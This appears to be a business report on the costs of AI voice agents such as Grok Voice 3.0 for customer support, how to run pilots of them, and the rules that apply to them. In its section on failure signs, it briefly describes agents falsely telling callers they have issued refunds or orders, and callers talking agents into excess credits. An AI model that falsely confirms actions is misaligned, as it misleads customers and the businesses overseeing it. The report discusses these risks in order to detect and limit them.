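Under per-minute pricing, the cost of a call rises in proportion to its length, so a 12-minute call to Grok costs twice as much as a six-minute one. Prepaid plans add the risk of paying for unused time. ElevenLabs sells 1,238 minutes for $99, or $0.08 each, but a business that uses only 800 of them pays more than $0.12 for each minute used.

OpenAI prices its GPT-Realtime models by the token, a small unit of text or sound. It counts one token for every 100 milliseconds of the caller's speech and one for every 50 milliseconds of the model's. It doesn't normally charge for silence, because the system filters it out. But the whole conversation is sent back to the model at every turn, so later turns cost more. OpenAI gives a discount when the system can reuse what it has already processed, which is called caching.

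*OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* lists GPT-Realtime-2's prices as $32 per million audio input tokens, $64 per million audio output tokens and $0.40 per million cached input tokens. Suppose a six-minute call has 20 turns, and the caller and the agent each speak for two and a half minutes. Their speech comes to 4,500 tokens, but resending the earlier conversation at each turn adds about 43,000. The table shows how much the cost of a call depends on caching. It leaves out the agent's written instructions and any reasoning. The longer call in the table has 40 turns.

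| Call length | Grok Voice 3.0 | GPT-Realtime-2, earlier speech all cached | GPT-Realtime-2, nothing cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | $0.48 | $0.26 | $1.61 |
| 12 minutes | $0.96 | $0.55 | $6.10 |

OpenAI describes caching as likely but not guaranteed, so most bills should be closer to the lower figure. xAI has estimated that OpenAI's model costs $0.10 a minute or more, which would make the six-minute call at least $0.60. That is possible if caching often fails, but the estimate comes from xAI's own marketing and concerns a competitor's price.

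OpenAI charges for a GPT-Live-1 voice session by the second, including silence and time spent waiting for the second model, and bills that model's work separately. A slow lookup therefore costs the business money as well as annoying the caller. OpenAI points out that a more expensive second model can lower the total cost if it finishes sooner.

Under per-resolution pricing, the supplier bears the cost of long and failed calls. If each call costs the supplier $0.54 and 70% are resolved, it must charge at least $0.77 per resolution to break even, or $1.08 if only 50% are resolved. The supplier also has a reason to count calls as resolved when the caller gave up, so the contract has to define "resolved" and specify who checks that calls meet the definition.

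Similar arguments arise over other billing units. Kharisma describes a money-transfer company that rejected pricing per interaction because each support ticket took about four exchanges, and the supplier would have charged for each exchange.

### Whether Grok costs less than its rivals

Token prices and per-minute prices are hard to compare directly, so Artificial Analysis measures what each model costs on the same task. *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, the Chinese edition of its leaderboard, explains the method. Each model answers the same 40 questions from Big Bench Audio, the spoken logic test. Artificial Analysis then divides the total cost by the length of the recorded questions and scales the result to one hour.

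The table gives Artificial Analysis' figures from early December.

| Model | Cost per hour of input audio | Compared with Grok Voice 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 High | $10.75 | 124% more |
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra | $5.83 | 21% more |
| **Grok Voice 3.0** | **$4.80** | |
| Eleven Realtime v1 Max | $4.80 | the same |
| GPT-Live-1 with Sol | $4.47 | 7% less |
| Phonic 1 (High) | $4.20 | 13% less |
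| Gemini 4 Live (High) | $4.15 | 14% less |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking (High) | $3.50 | 27% less |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | $0.84 | 83% less |

SpaceXSI's claim that Grok "costs less than other frontier models" is true of the two OpenAI models it compared Grok with. 杨 reports that the cost comparison at launch named only GPT-Live-1 with Astra and GPT-Realtime-2.1. The launch post's main table also included Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, which costs 27% less than Grok. Artificial Analysis listed the same prices in mid-November for all the models then on its leaderboard, so a later price cut probably doesn't explain Gemini's lower price.

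How Grok's price compares with OpenAI's depends on the OpenAI model. GPT-Realtime-2 with high reasoning costs $4.14 an hour, which is less than Grok and less than half the price of its own successor, but it scores only 39.8% on τ-Voice.

Riley gives the cost per task as 2.5 cents for Grok, 3 cents for GPT-Live-1 and 5.5 cents for GPT-Realtime-2.1. These appear to be the hourly prices converted to the length of a task. At $4.80 an hour, 2.5 cents covers just under 19 seconds of audio on Grok. The same length would cost about 3 cents on GPT-Live-1 and between 5.5 and 6 cents on GPT-Realtime-2.1. A "task" here is therefore one logic question of about 19 seconds, not a support call. A six-minute call on Grok costs about 20 times as much.

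The measurement also leaves out some of what makes support calls expensive. Each logic question is a single turn, so a model priced by the token doesn't have to reprocess a long conversation. GPT-Live-1's second model may do little work on short puzzles and much more on a call with several lookups, which would make the real cost gap between GPT-Live-1 and Grok wider than 21%. But on a call with long silences, token pricing would compare better than the table suggests.

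### A worked example

Suppose a business puts Grok on its support line under these assumptions:

- Every call lasts six minutes.
- The business uses one of SpaceXSI's phone numbers, so it pays $0.09 a minute.
- The agent resolves 70% of calls. This is Starlink's containment figure, treated generously as a resolution rate.
- The other 30% go to a person, at $6 a call.

The agent costs 6 × $0.09 = $0.54 per call. Dividing by 0.70 gives $0.77 for each call it resolves. That figure is useful for comparing suppliers, but it leaves out the people who handle the other calls. Including them, the average call costs:

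$0.54 + 0.30 × $6 = $2.34

A business that previously paid $6 for every call would save $3.66, or 61%. More than three-quarters of the remaining cost is human labour. In general:

Cost per resolved call = *p* × *t* / *r*

Average cost per call = *p* × *t* + (1 − *r*) × *h*

Here *p* is the price per minute, *t* the length of the call in minutes, *r* the resolution rate and *h* the cost of a call handled by a person.

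The formula includes six minutes of agent time even for calls that go to a person. Someone who asks for a person immediately will use much less agent time. But an employee may need longer to help a customer who has spent six minutes failing to get help, especially if the agent's notes don't reach the employee.

### Changing the call length and resolution rate

The next table gives the average cost per call for other lengths and resolution rates, still with $6 for a human-handled call.

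| Call length | 50% resolved | 70% resolved | 85% resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | $3.27 | $2.07 | $1.17 |
| 6 minutes | $3.54 | $2.34 | $1.44 |
| 12 minutes | $4.08 | $2.88 | $1.98 |

Doubling the call from six minutes to 12 adds $0.54, as does a nine-point fall in the resolution rate. An extra minute spent confirming an address costs the business $0.09, which is worth paying if it prevents as few as two handoffs per hundred calls.

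By the same reasoning, version 3.0 has to resolve three more calls in every hundred than version 1.0 to justify its higher rate, because version 1.0 at $0.05 a minute would save $0.18 on a six-minute call. Version 3.0 scored almost 20 points higher on τ-Voice and 14 points higher on the Arena's Task Success Rate in mid-November, so the extra $0.03 a minute is probably good value on most support lines.

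### What a human-handled call costs

The $6 is an assumption, and each business should replace it with its own figure. In a January press release on the cost of AI support, the research and advisory company Gartner (2026) said that $3 per resolution is more than many offshore agents cost when they serve consumers. The table therefore uses $3 as a low case, while the $12 case only illustrates more expensive support.

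| Cost of a human-handled call | Average cost with Grok | Saving | Resolution rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $1.44 | 52% | 18% |
| $6 | $2.34 | 61% | 9% |
| $12 | $4.14 | 66% | 4.5% |

The break-even rate is the cost of the agent's time divided by the cost of a human-handled call, and it is very low in every case. If a failure led only to a handoff, an agent that resolved one call in five would pay for itself even against cheap offshore labour.

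### When the agent gets it wrong

Some failures never reach a person during the call. The agent may refund the wrong order, or send a router that doesn't fit the customer's equipment, as DishyTech says happened to Starlink customers. These calls count as contained, and the cost comes later. They add a third term to the average:

Average cost per problem = *p* × *t* + (1 − *c*) × *h* + *c* × *w* × *k*

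Here, *c* is the containment rate, *w* is the share of contained calls that go wrong, and *k* is the average cost of fixing one. The table uses the same six-minute call, 70% containment and $6 cost per human-handled call.

| Share of contained calls that go wrong | $6 to put right | $30 to put right | $100 to put right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.55 | $3.39 | $5.84 |
| 10% | $2.76 | $4.44 | $9.34 |
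| 20% | $3.18 | $6.54 | $16.34 |

If a fifth of the agent's contained calls go wrong, it becomes more expensive than using people for every call once the average mistake costs more than about $26. The agent still saves money if a mistake only leads to one more call to a person, but the saving can disappear if the company has to ship a second device or loses a subscriber.

People make mistakes too, so a fair comparison should count only the errors the agent makes beyond what a person would. But the table shows why a low price per minute is a poor reason to let an agent issue refunds or order hardware unsupervised.

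### Comparing models by total cost

OpenAI advises developers to compare models by cost per successful task, including the cost of failed attempts, so that a cheap model doesn't look better just because it completes less work. The table below also adds the cost of having a person handle each failure.

This estimate assumes that calls last six minutes and that an hour on the phone costs the same as Artificial Analysis' figure for an hour of input audio. It also assumes that every failed call goes to a person, at a cost of $6. It uses the Arena's Task Success Rate from early December to approximate the success rate on simple calls, and the original τ-Voice scores for hard ones. Phone charges are extra for every model.

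| Model | Six minutes of agent time | Average total, simple calls | Average total, hard calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Live | $0.08 | $0.41 | $4.28 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking (High) | $0.35 | $1.19 | $2.23 |
| Gemini 4 Live (High) | $0.42 | $0.97 | $1.92 |
| Phonic 1 (High) | $0.42 | $0.79 | $1.63 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | $0.48 | $0.79 | $2.18 |
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra | $0.58 | $1.29 | $2.11 |
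| GPT-Realtime-2.1 High | $1.08 | $1.60 | $4.33 |

For bookings and simple orders, Gemini 3.8 Live costs about half as much overall as Grok, because it completes nearly as many tasks at less than a fifth of the price. On hard calls, it costs almost twice as much as Grok, even though it is the cheapest model per minute, because seven in ten of them would need a person.

Grok and GPT-Live-1 are about equal on hard calls. GPT-Live-1 costs $0.10 more for six minutes, which it would recover by resolving two more calls in every hundred, a difference too small to detect with the original τ-Voice test. On the newer τ-Voice 2.0, GPT-Live-1 appears to lead by about 14 points, and the extra resolved calls would make it roughly $0.74 cheaper per call than Grok. Phonic 1 has a lower price and a higher score.

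An earlier comparison by Artificial Analysis shows the same effect. In August, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live cost $1.50 an hour and completed 74.6% of Arena tasks, while Grok Voice 2.0 cost $4.80 an hour and completed 94.7%. A six-minute call was $0.33 cheaper with Gemini, but if a person handled each failed call for $6, the average total would be $1.67 for Gemini and $0.80 for Grok.

These totals are probably too low for real calls. In many of the failures on both tests, the agent took a wrong action or none at all, and the business might not discover this until the customer called back.

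### Forecasts of what AI support will cost

Gartner predicts that generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolution by 2030 because data centres are becoming more expensive, AI suppliers will stop subsidizing growth and start seeking profits, and companies will use AI for more complex problems that consume more tokens and require expensive staff. Patrick Quinlan, a Gartner analyst, expects full automation to be "prohibitively expensive for most organizations".

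The worked example's $0.77 is well below Gartner's $3. At a 70% resolution rate, the combined price of the agent and phone line would have to rise from $0.09 to $0.35 a minute for a resolved call to cost $3. Gartner's press release doesn't show how it calculated the figure, but model usage is only part of the bill. Clark's *Will AI Cost More Than Offshore Human Agents in Customer Service?* adds the software that coordinates the agent's work, controls on what the agent may do, and the systems that find relevant documents.

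These costs are largely fixed, so they weigh most on small support lines. Suppose a business spends $10,000 a month on staff and software to run the agent, on top of the $0.54 per call:

| Calls a month | Fixed cost per call | Cost per resolved call |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $0.50 | $1.49 |
| 10,000 | $1.00 | $2.20 |
| 5,000 | $2.00 | $3.63 |

At 5,000 calls a month, this business's cost per resolved call would already be above Gartner's $3. If its human agents cost $3 a call, adding Grok would raise the average cost to $3.44 a call, including handoffs. If they cost $6 a call, adding Grok would save money.

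Customer Service Manager's *Gartner's AI Cost Prediction Is Wrong* disputes the forecast and blames suppliers that charge for usage whatever the outcome. Paying per resolution would protect a business from some of that risk, but the price would still have to cover the supplier's own costs.

Recent prices are mixed evidence for Gartner's prediction. Grok's 60% price increase fits it, as does the rise from $4.14 to $10.75 an hour between GPT-Realtime-2 and its successor. But GPT-Live-1 with Astra costs about half as much as GPT-Realtime-2.1 and does much better on hard calls, and Gemini 3.8 Live handles simple calls for $0.84 an hour.

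Regulation could raise costs even if models become cheaper. Gartner expects that rules guaranteeing access to a human will increase the volume of human-assisted service by 30% by 2028. If handoffs in the worked example rose by the same proportion, from 30% to 39% of calls, the average cost would rise from $2.34 to $2.88. Halving Grok's price to $0.04 a minute would offset less than half of that increase.

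## Choosing the calls and running a pilot

A business should start with calls where it can check the result and a mistake does little harm. It can give the agent more authority once a pilot shows that the agent handles those calls well.

### Uses, sales routes and customers

In its listing on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's store for business software, xAI suggests Grok Voice for customer support, phone sales, appointment booking and restaurant reservations. The model also handles requests from Tesla drivers. 杨 reports that they can order coffee or book dinner from the car through Grok Bot, xAI's AI agent for longer jobs.

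A company with its own developers can connect directly to the Voice Agent API. Others can use the Voice Agent Builder, a no-code tool that xAI opened in beta on 1 July. According to Basenor's *xAI Launches Grok Voice Agent Builder Beta for Developers*, the tool includes phone connections, document search, guardrails and monitoring, and businesses can keep their existing phone numbers. Peers' *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor* describes it as a way for small businesses to have AI answer service calls.

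Businesses can also access the model through AWS, Cloudflare or LiveKit. LiteLLM's *xAI Voice Agent (Realtime API)* describes another option, a gateway that lets one program use models from several suppliers.

For large companies, xAI has a sales team and advertises health-data agreements, storage in the EU and an option to have xAI retain no data. A business that chooses the no-retention option needs its own recordings and tool logs to judge a pilot.

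The best-documented users are Starlink, which has the same owner as the model, and Tesla, which Musk also runs. xAI's customer stories also include Vapi, a voice-agent platform that uses Grok for its voices, and Gopuff, a delivery company that uses it for a shopping agent. Neither is a clear example of an outside company running its support line on Grok Voice.

ServiceNow, which created EVA-Bench, endorsed the model at launch. Riley quotes Nitin Aggarwal, a senior director of product management there, as saying it "pairs top accuracy with a natural, responsive conversation." The quotation confirms that ServiceNow stands by Grok's result on its test, but it doesn't show that the company or its customers use Grok on real calls.

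### Sorting the calls

A business can sort its calls by asking three questions about each type:

1. How soon, and how reliably, can we check that the call ended well?
2. How much does a mistake cost, including one that nobody notices during the call?
3. What does the agent need permission to do?

How much freedom the agent gets should depend on the worst of the three answers, because an average could hide a serious risk. The table applies the questions to four calls.

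| Call | Checking the outcome | Cost of a mistake | Authority needed | Where to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | Immediate: compare the answer with the order record | Usually one more call | Read one customer's orders | Agent handles the whole call |
| Hardware replacement | Slow: the new device has to arrive and work | A wasted shipment and days without service | Create a shipment | Agent diagnoses, a person approves the order |
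| Service credit | Easy to check the amount, harder to check whether the customer was owed it | Small each time, but callers can repeat it | Give away money | Agent applies credits that software has calculated |
| Account takeover report | Hard: the caller may be the thief | A stolen account, or an owner locked out | Freeze or restore access | Agent passes the caller to a trained person |

Even an order-status call has some risk, since the agent could tell a customer's former partner where the customer now lives. Having the agent look up orders with a tool that returns only the delivery date and the carrier's name removes most of that risk.

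The business should count a hardware replacement call as resolved only after checking, several days after delivery, that the customer has a working connection. The order system can accept an order for the wrong device, and the customer may not find out until a week later, as happened with the incompatible Starlink routers.

Reports of account takeovers are the worst calls to start with. A thief can report a takeover to lock out the real owner, and may already control the phone number or email address on file. The agent could place a short, reversible freeze on refunds and contact detail changes, then transfer the caller. It shouldn't restore access or reveal anything about the account.

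Safeguards can change these ratings. A spending cap lowers the cost of a mistake, and a follow-up text message makes the outcome easier to check. If software works out the credit for each outage from network records, the agent doesn't have to decide who deserves one, and credit calls become almost as safe as order-status calls.

### Writing the rules and setting limits

The pilot starts with a written policy for the chosen calls. Staff often rely on unwritten exceptions, such as waiving a delivery fee for a long-standing customer, and the agent will miss these or make up others. Two experienced employees can test a draft by applying it separately to 50 old cases, and the policy isn't ready if their answers differ.

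The agent should have only the tools those calls need. Grok can connect to a server that offers tools through MCP, a common standard for linking AI models to other software. According to SpaceXSI's *Speech to Speech* documentation, the agent gets every tool on the server unless the developer lists the permitted ones, so an agent meant for order-status calls could end up with a refund tool.

eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* recommends settling which identity an AI agent uses, what permissions it has, which actions need approval and how to revoke its access. A separate login for the phone agent helps with all four. The business can see which changes the agent made, and can cut off its access without affecting anyone else.

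The next step is to set caps on credits and refunds in the payment software, where a caller can't persuade the agent to exceed them. A business needs at least three: one per transaction, one per customer per month and one for all calls in a day. If a trick for getting refunds spreads on social media, a daily cap of $1,000 limits the loss to that amount each day. The software should also give each refund request its own reference number, so that it doesn't pay twice if the agent sends the same request again.

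Identity checks should happen outside the conversation as well. For example, the business's server can text a one-time code to the number on file, check the digits the caller types and then unlock the tools for that account only. Access then doesn't depend on the model's judgment of whether an answer is close enough, and a misheard number can't open another customer's account. Caller ID alone isn't enough, because criminals can fake it.

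The last set of rules covers handoffs. Reasonable triggers include:

- a request for a person, the first time the caller makes it
- two failed identity checks
- two errors from the same tool
- any mention of fraud, injury or legal action
- a troubleshooting step that the caller has already tried

A business also needs a way to handle calls that the agent can't finish at night, when employees may not be available. Starlink's agent can schedule a callback, and Tech Newsday reports that it asks for the caller's availability and time zone. A business that does the same should keep the case open until an employee has spoken to the customer.

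### Replaying recorded calls

Recordings of past calls let a business test the agent on its own customers' accents, phone lines and problems. A random sample of about 200 calls of each type shows how the agent usually performs. A second, smaller set should contain calls that went badly, such as those with angry callers, bad lines or attempted fraud. The business should first check that its privacy notice allows it to send recordings to an AI supplier.

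The test can use recordings of real callers for the opening of each call and for any names and numbers, but an employee has to play the caller for the rest of the conversation, working from a card with the facts of the case. The recorded replies won't fit if the voice agent asks a different question from the original employee, such as asking for a postcode instead of an order number.

Each test needs a copy of the customer database as it stood before the original call. After the test, the business compares the copy with the correct result, much as τ-Voice does. The business should run every case at least three times, because EVA-Bench found a large gap between getting a scenario right once and getting it right every time.

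A short test can miss serious mistakes because they are rare. If the agent makes none in *n* independent calls, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 300 calls without a serious mistake, the agent might still make one in as many as 1 in 100 calls. Repeating a case adds less evidence than testing a new one, so 100 cases run three times each give weaker assurance than 300 different cases.

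### Increasing the agent's freedom in stages

SpaceXSI's own support team followed a cautious sequence when it gave text tickets to Grok Bot. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, joined the company on 14 August, and the two support teams merged. They connected Grok Bot to their ticketing and issue-tracking systems and had it work as if it owned the tickets (SpaceXSI, 2026). At first it could write only internal notes, and a person had to approve every change it wanted to make. This let the team check whether Grok Bot understood a problem before any customer saw its work.

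As the results became more reliable, the team added evaluations and a step-by-step record, or trace, of the agent's actions in each run. It used these to find where a run had gone wrong and adjust the setup. SpaceXSI reports resolving tickets for as little as $0.20 to $0.30 each.

*Using Grok Bot to detect and respond to incidents* (Bowie and Hopkinson, 2026) describes a later stage. After an incident on 18 September, a bot cleared 204 tickets in about ten minutes, and a support engineer reviewed and approved the batch. That is about three seconds a ticket, so the engineer can't have read each one closely. Batch approval is reasonable when every customer has the same problem and needs the same answer, but it would be a poor way to approve 204 different refunds.

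Phone calls need a different version of these stages because the customer is waiting on the line. In the first stage, an employee takes the call while the agent only listens and records what it would have done. In the second, the agent talks to the customer but can only submit requests, which an employee reviews after the call. It might say, "I've asked for a replacement, and you'll get a text when we've approved it." In the third, the agent completes actions below the caps, and employees review a random sample.

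A business can set the conditions for moving to each stage in advance. For example, it might move to the third stage after employees have approved 300 requests in a row without a correction. By the rule above, that puts the error rate below about 1%, if the employees caught every mistake.

### Splitting live calls at random

The live test should send a random share of eligible customers to the agent, perhaps 10%, and the rest to people. If the business sends the agent only night calls, or only callers who choose it from a menu, the two groups will differ in ways that have nothing to do with the agent. The business should assign customers rather than individual calls, so that someone who calls back stays in the same group.

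The agent's results have to include every customer who starts with the agent, even those who hang up or reach a person. The invented figures below, for groups of 1,000 callers each, show why.

| Group | Customers | Call again within seven days | Repeat-call rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finishes the call | 700 | 84 | 12% |
| Agent hands the call to a person | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| **Everyone assigned to the agent** | **1,000** | **174** | **17.4%** |
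| **Everyone assigned to people** | **1,000** | **150** | **15%** |

Customers assigned to the agent called back more often overall than those assigned to people. Comparing the 12% with the 15% would make the agent look better only because it passed on the harder calls.

The number of customers the test needs depends on the size of the difference the business wants to detect. For two equal groups, a common approximation is:

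*n* = 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *n* is the number of customers in each group, *p* is the expected rate and *d* is the difference. A test of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of *d*. If the repeat-call rate is 20%, detecting a five-point difference requires 16 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or 1,024 customers in each group. Detecting a two-point difference requires 6,400 in each group.

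If the agent gets 10% of customers, the human group is nine times as large, so the agent group needs only about 570 customers. A business with 200 eligible customers a day would reach that number in about four weeks, and would then need another week to see who calls back.

To compare satisfaction, the business should ask both groups the same question, by the same method and equally soon after the call. It should include customers who hung up, or the agent's score will come mainly from people who were patient enough to finish. The business can then put the measured rates into the cost formula and time the calls separately.

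### Pinning the model version

Businesses that used the alias grok-voice-latest had no time to test Grok Voice 3.0 before it took over their calls. SpaceXSI's *Release Notes* show that the company switched the alias on launch day, though it had given a week's notice before moving it to version 2.0.

A developer pins the current version by setting the model name to grok-voice-3.0 when opening the connection. Sample code, such as Cloudflare's for xAI's voice model, may use the alias instead, so every place where the name appears is worth checking. LiteLLM's model table still lists the alias as version 1.0. LiteLLM's sample configuration also shows how to split calls between Grok and an OpenAI model. A business that copies this part would be running two different agents under one name and would need to test both.

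Pinning a version of the model doesn't guarantee that it will stay available. SpaceXSI deprecated Grok Voice 2.0 on the day it launched 3.0, which means that it now advises customers to move, and its documentation no longer lists version 1.0. The company may also redirect requests from an old version to a new one, as it did with its speech-recognition product. It released a new version of that product on 17 September and began redirecting all requests for the old one on 2 October, so businesses that had pinned the old version were moved to the new model 15 days after its release.

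Before changing versions, a business should replay its recorded calls and compare more than the success rate. *MTVA-Bench* (2026), a test of the language models inside cascaded voice agents, found that a new model can complete more tasks but make its transitions to using tools harder to follow, or speak better but follow rules less reliably. The retest should therefore include:

- completed tasks, with the database checked after each call
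- refund rules, including callers who argue, lie or claim to be staff
- names, numbers and amounts, both heard and spoken
- every language on the line
- interruptions, pauses and delay
- handoffs, including one that fails

If the new version passes, it can take a random 5% to 10% of the agent's calls for a week before it takes the rest. The business also needs a plan in case the results are bad and the supplier has already withdrawn the old version. Usually, the plan will be to send more calls to people or keep a second supplier's model tested and ready.

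### Signs that the agent is failing

Misheard names and numbers show up first as failed lookups, repeated requests to spell something and corrections from callers. Overall transcription accuracy can hide these errors. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) compares two speech-recognition models that each have a word error rate of about 10%. One preserved 87% of exact values, such as phone numbers and file paths, and the other only 79%. If a call needs a name, an order number and an address, an agent that hears each one correctly 95% of the time will get all three right on only 86% of calls.

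Developers can give Grok up to 100 key terms, such as product names, that it should expect to hear. Customers' names won't fit in such a short list, so keypad entry is still safer for anything that identifies an account.

False confirmations are harder to notice because the caller leaves satisfied. A business can search each day's transcripts for phrases such as "I've refunded" or "your order is on its way" and match them against successful tool calls. If a promise has no matching action, the business needs to call the customer back. The order system should also send a text message after each order or refund, so the customer doesn't have to rely on the agent's word.

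Reviewers need to listen to some calls, because a transcript doesn't always show what the caller heard. *τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues, 2026) found a clear audible error in 20% of Grok Voice 1.0's utterances, compared with 6% to 9% for the OpenAI and Google systems. Common errors across all the systems included mispronounced words and wrong numbers, dates or amounts of money. The simulated callers read transcripts, so these errors couldn't lower the task scores, but a real customer could write down the wrong amount.

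If callers have learned to persuade the agent to give them credits, the average credit will rise, many credits will be exactly at the cap, and different customers will tell the same story. If the human group grants four credits per 100 calls and the agent grants nine in the same week, somebody should listen to the calls in which the agent gave credits.

Results in other languages need to be measured separately, because an average made up mostly of English calls can hide poor results elsewhere. Ray and colleagues tested five voice configurations in six languages. Average task completion in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi was within about three points of English, but it was 14.7 points lower in Korean and 8.4 points lower in Mandarin. Failed name lookups caused much of the trouble. On OpenAI's and Google's systems, exact lookups succeeded in 81% to 85% of English calls but only 26% to 56% of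 Korean ones. The Korean lookups often failed because the agent put the family name in the wrong field.

Grok Voice 1.0 had the highest task completion in every language, averaging 75.1%, and its best and worst languages were less than nine points apart. But it scored lowest for natural, correctly spoken language, and its calls averaged 24.7 minutes, compared with 12 to 14 minutes for its rivals. At the current price, a call that long would cost almost $2. Version 3.0 may well be better on all these measures, and a pilot with native speakers would show whether it is. On 2 December, *EVA-Bench Goes Multilingual* (Bogavelli, 2026) announced that ServiceNow had also extended its own test beyond English.

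A small configuration error can also make service worse. Developers can tell Grok which language to expect, but for Spanish they have to name a regional variety, such as Mexican Spanish. If they enter just "Spanish", the system ignores the setting without an error message and detects the language itself.

The containment rate can include callers who gave up trying to reach a person. Better signs of this problem are calls that end soon after the caller says "agent" or "representative", long waits between that request and a person answering, and promised callbacks that nobody made. A manager can also ring the line once a week, ask for a person and time the wait.

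### Telling callers and giving them a person

Starlink's agent opens calls with "Hi there, I'm an AI assistant powered by Grok," according to Tech Newsday. The law in many places now requires a similar disclosure, and some rules also guarantee access to a person.

| Place | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Under the AI Act, providers must design AI systems that talk to people so that those people know it's AI, unless this is obvious | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
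| EU | Financial firms that sell through online tools such as chatbots must let consumers ask for a person before signing, and in some cases afterwards | Applies since 19 June 2026 |
| Spain | Large companies and providers of basic services can't make an automated system the only way to get help | Companies have until 28 December 2026 to comply |
| Utah | A business must disclose that it's using generative AI if a consumer clearly asks | Current version since 7 May 2025 |
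| Maine | A business must tell consumers about an AI that they could reasonably mistake for a person, including on the phone | In force since 24 September 2025 |
| California | Food-delivery platforms must offer a person when automated support can't solve the problem | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| US, federal | AI voices count as artificial voices under the rules on automated calls, so many outgoing calls need prior consent | In force since 8 February 2024 |
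| US, federal | The Keep Call Centers in America Act would require companies to disclose AI and transfer callers to a person in the US on request | Pending since July 2025 |

The US has no general federal law requiring businesses to tell callers that they are talking to an AI. The pending Senate bill would change that, but it lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. The EU has no general right to a human agent, though the European Commission raised the issue in its 2025 consultation on a planned Digital Fairness Act.

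The AI Act's duty falls on the provider. A business that builds its own agent on the Voice Agent API may count as the provider, so it shouldn't assume that SpaceXSI has met the duty. The simplest policy for a company with customers in several places is to disclose the AI in the first sentence of every call and to transfer anyone who asks for a person. Rules on recording calls are separate and may require another announcement.

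### Call-centre jobs

Companies that use AI for support have reported needing fewer people. SpaceXSI received 175% more support tickets after the merger but hired nobody, and it estimates that it "might have hired 200 additional people" without Grok Bot. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, said in September 2025 that AI agents had helped the company cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000.

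Both companies sell AI support agents, so they have a reason to make the savings sound large. SpaceXSI's figure of 200 is also an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. But layoff counts leave out jobs that companies never create, so they could understate the effect on people looking for call-centre work.

Other evidence suggests a slower change in staffing. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 agents. The company began recruiting people again in 2025, after its chief executive said cost-cutting had hurt quality. In a Gartner survey from October 2025, only 20% of customer service leaders had reduced staff because of AI.

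AI can also help human agents instead of replacing them. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 support agents who received suggested replies from an AI system. The agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and newer workers gained the most. With that gain, though, a company with a fixed number of calls would need fewer agents.

Grok Voice could affect jobs more directly than such tools because it handles whole calls. If Starlink's agent really handles about 14,000 calls on a weekday without passing them to a person, staff would otherwise have had to answer those calls, or the callers would have gone without help. Starlink offered little phone support before, so some of the calls probably replaced tickets and unanswered complaints rather than the work of existing phone staff.

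Cutting jobs before the pilot ends would also skew its results. With too few human agents, handoffs take longer, and the comparison group gets worse service, which makes the AI look better than it is.
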